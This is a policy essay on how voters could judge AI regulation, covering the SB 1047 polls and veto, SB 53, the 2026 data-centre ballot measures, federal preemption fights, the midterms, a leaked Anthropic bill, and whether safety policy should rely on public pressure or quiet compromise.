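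The last row is more useful for understanding cues. The question listed Hinton, Bengio, Elon Musk and a large trade union on one side, and Nancy Pelosi, San Francisco's mayor and many start-ups on the other. Support was 14 points lower than for the agreed wording. The arguments also changed, so the names may not explain the whole drop, but it is reasonable for people to be less sure when they hear that well-known figures disagree.

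### The veto and the law that followed

The legislature passed SB 1047 easily, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether people were using a model for anything risky, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

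A law that misses some dangers can still reduce others. Newsom's argument works only if the bill would have made people so complacent about small models that it did more harm than good, and that is very hard to show.

Newsom then asked a group of experts to help the state design better rules. Brice (2024) reports in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that Li was one of the group's leaders. Wiener drew on the group's work to write a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It kept the vetoed bill's published safety plans, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, but dropped the shutdown requirement, the compulsory audits and the power to sue over catastrophic harm.

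SB 53 also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Newsom signed it a year after his veto, so regulating models by size can't have been his decisive objection. He more likely signed SB 53 because its duties were lighter and the industry was less hostile. A voter who had taken the veto message at face value would have expected a very different law.

### What a careful voter could have concluded

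In September 2024, a voter could have settled several points in an evening without trusting anyone. The bill's text or a neutral summary would have shown that it had no licensing system and a $100 million threshold, which was enough to dismiss the claim that ordinary start-ups would face huge fines. The fear that the bill would harm open models was harder to dismiss, because it covered some modified versions of models and made the original developer responsible for precautions.

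The voter could then have looked at each side's interests. LeCun's employer gave away its models and disliked the bill. Li had founded an AI company whose investors included Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that led the campaign against SB 1047. Two of the first three signatories of the academics' letter, Ion Stoica and Matei Zaharia, had co-founded the AI and data company Databricks. These interests don't show that the critics were wrong. Among the bill's supporters, the Center for AI Safety had co-sponsored it, and the center's purpose is to reduce the risks the bill addressed.

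Calvert's work suggests giving more weight to people who spoke against their own interests. Employees of leading AI companies signed a statement supporting the bill, in which they called testing for severe harms "feasible and appropriate", according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Anthropic, which would have had to obey the law, first lobbied for changes and then wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk, who owned an AI company, also backed it. This support is fairly good evidence that companies could afford to comply, but weaker evidence that the law would have prevented a catastrophe.

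Two hard questions would have remained: how likely a catastrophe was within a few years, and whether companies would have stopped releasing open models. Bengio, Hinton and LeCun were experts on the technology behind the first question, and they disagreed. Li knew better than most people what universities would lose without open models. But the second question depended on whether companies' lawyers would block releases because of the bill, and none of these computer scientists had special expertise in liability.

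So a careful voter who took the risk of catastrophe seriously had somewhat more reason to support the bill than to oppose it, but no reason to be confident. A voter who gave more weight to open research could reasonably have opposed it. Both could have rejected the worst arguments on their own side. Because the bill was vetoed, nobody can check what it would have done.

### The votes on data centres

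The clearest popular verdict on AI so far concerns data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict them, by CNBC's count, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, Capital B reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

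Opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Residents can judge these better than they can judge frontier AI. They know what they pay for electricity, they can ask people in a town that already has a data centre, and they'll find out within a few years whether the warnings were right. They can still be mistaken, for example about how much one data centre would add to their bills.

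The results are very little evidence of whether voters can recognise a helpful safety policy, because nobody asked them about testing, audits or dangerous models. A town that refuses a data centre may protect its water supply without changing what AI can do, because the developer can build somewhere else. If enough towns refuse, AI development might slow, which some safety campaigners would welcome. But a voter who wanted cheaper electricity didn't choose to slow AI development, and may not have considered it.

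Opponents won nearly all of these votes, but that also exaggerates how unpopular data centres are nationally, because opponents tend to force a vote where they expect to win. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, far fewer people wanted to keep data centres out when the alternative included guardrails, a choice that a yes-or-no ballot doesn't offer. The votes do show that people will act on their worries about AI when the drawbacks are local, even against a rich industry.

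### Override and the 2026 midterms

People unite more easily against a policy than behind one, as the fights over federal attempts to override state AI laws have shown. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use a budget bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* found that 59% of voters opposed this, and that Republicans opposed it by 50% to 31%. The group campaigns to protect children online and framed one of its questions around protecting them, but the Senate was even more one-sided, voting 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

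Voters could judge the ban fairly easily because it offered no national safety rules in exchange for the state laws. Leicht observes in *Seductive Salience* that the ban's opponents ranged from Nashville artists to people who feared an AI catastrophe. They could agree to stop it without agreeing on anything else, but they split once Congress began discussing what a national law should contain. A new override bill with federal testing rules would be much harder for the same voters to judge.

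Both the AI industry and its critics spent money on candidates in the 2026 midterm elections. Candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Industry-funded campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) in Transformer, a publication about AI policy.

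This is weak evidence that voters preferred the pro-safety groups' policies. In a landslide, a group that backed mostly winners may have backed the winning party, or chosen candidates who were already ahead. Transformer also thought that AI as an issue had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. And a voter who saw an advertisement from one of these groups would have had to know who paid for it, and the research on interest groups suggests that most wouldn't.

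### When the parties take sides

Party labels could soon replace these obscure cues. Jacobson and colleagues studied state AI laws passed between 2019 and 2022, with cases from Idaho, Colorado and Illinois, to find out why the parties had cooperated. AI wasn't yet associated with either party, and legislators listened to academics whom both sides found credible. Sponsors could also avoid subjects on which the parties already had fixed positions, such as policing, by presenting a bill as a matter of, for example, insurance.

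Cooperation became harder as lobbying grew more organised and legislators moved from mild measures to stronger ones. Jacobson and colleagues' survey of legislators can't show how much harder it has become, because it took place in late 2021 and early 2022 and only about 2% of those invited replied. But their explanation implies that the policies most likely to matter, such as powers to block a model, are also the most likely to divide the parties.

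The SB 1047 polls show how much support for a bill can depend on who is named as backing or opposing it. With the wording agreed with Ball, 68% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans supported the bill. When the question named Musk as a supporter and Pelosi as a critic, the figures were 50% and 47%. The gap between the parties shrank from 15 points to 3, mainly because Democratic support fell.

A Democrat who wanted to follow the party on SB 1047 would have had trouble, because a Democrat wrote the bill, a Democratic legislature passed it, and a Democratic governor vetoed it. When a party is split like this, people who follow politics closely can be more likely to get a politician's position wrong. *Heuristics Behaving Badly* examined what Americans knew about their senators' positions on seven prominent votes. It found that people who followed politics were the most likely to be right about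 a senator who had voted with the party, but also the most likely to be wrong about one who had broken with it.

### How strong is a "safety bill"?

A label can mislead even when voters know who is behind a bill. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthropic presents itself as unusually concerned about safety and is one of the companies the bill would regulate. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress.

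Under the draft, the organisations that evaluate models would not need a licence. The government could block a model only if it convinced a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. That could be very hard to prove before release, because a test may show that a model could help someone build a weapon without showing that anybody is about to do it. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said this part was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

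Each of these choices can be defended. Licensing could leave too few evaluators, and a court can stop officials from blocking a model for political reasons. A weaker bill may do more good if it has a better chance of passing. In an invented example, the stronger bill would prevent six units of harm and has a 20% chance of becoming law, while the weaker one would prevent three and has a 60% chance. The weaker bill would prevent more harm on average (1.8 units against 1.2). But if it would also cancel state laws that prevent two units, it would add only one unit if passed, or 0.6 on average.

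How a voter should rank the two bills therefore depends on what the override clause removes, and in October even Anthropic thought the clause's wording was unclear. The voter can't just ask which bill is stricter or trust the one from the "safety" company. The advocates' criticism was a useful warning to read the details, but they want strong rules, so praise from them would have been more surprising and more informative.

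### Public pressure or quiet compromise

Some people who want AI regulation would rather keep parts of it out of mass politics because the details matter so much. Leicht argues that once the public cares about an AI issue, politicians attach it to whatever they were already campaigning on. The resulting law depends more on the economy or anger at big companies than on whether it would work. Leicht accepts this for policies that can't pass without public support, such as large payments to people who lose their jobs to AI. But frontier safety rules and international treaties need precision, because a slightly wrong version can do harm. For instance, heavy-handed rules might lead companies to keep their best models for internal use, where outsiders have less influence over them.

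*Should AI safety be a mass movement?* also leans towards persuading officials before the public. It points out that governments deal with asteroids and biological weapons without much public demand, and that a popular campaign could split voters into parties for and against safety. It treats climate activism as a good counterexample, because that movement won wide support for action on a danger that lay mostly in the future.

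The case for public pressure is that companies will lobby in private whether or not campaigners go public. SB 1047 had majority support in most polls, but its opponents only had to persuade Governor Newsom to veto it, and few voters cared enough to punish him for doing so. Andreessen Horowitz hired a lobbyist with close ties to Newsom. The American Prospect reports that in the same year, a California plan to tax technology platforms to fund local journalism ended in a last-minute private deal with Google. The state dropped the tax in return for voluntary contributions.

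Leicht answers that companies that refuse every compromise will face angrier voters and worse laws later, so settling early is in their interest. Leicht also rejects the comparison with small charities fighting the tobacco industry, because AI safety groups now have money and access to policymakers. But a company will settle early only if it believes voters will turn against it. Quiet negotiation therefore depends on someone being able to rouse voters, and it works best for campaigners who have already shown that they can.

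California's experience fits either view. A loud fight over SB 1047 ended in a veto, and a calmer process with experts then produced SB 53. Leicht could say that the calmer process produced a law after conflict had failed to. Advocates of public pressure could say that the state would never have convened the experts without the fight, and that the strongest parts of SB 1047 were lost in the calmer process.

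Leicht admits to being troubled by the objection that this approach is undemocratic because it delays the public's say. Leicht proposes letting elected representatives work out a solution first and letting voters judge their record afterwards. That may be fair for job losses, which voters will notice, but it is a poor safeguard for policies against rare catastrophes, because their record will usually look good whether or not the law works.
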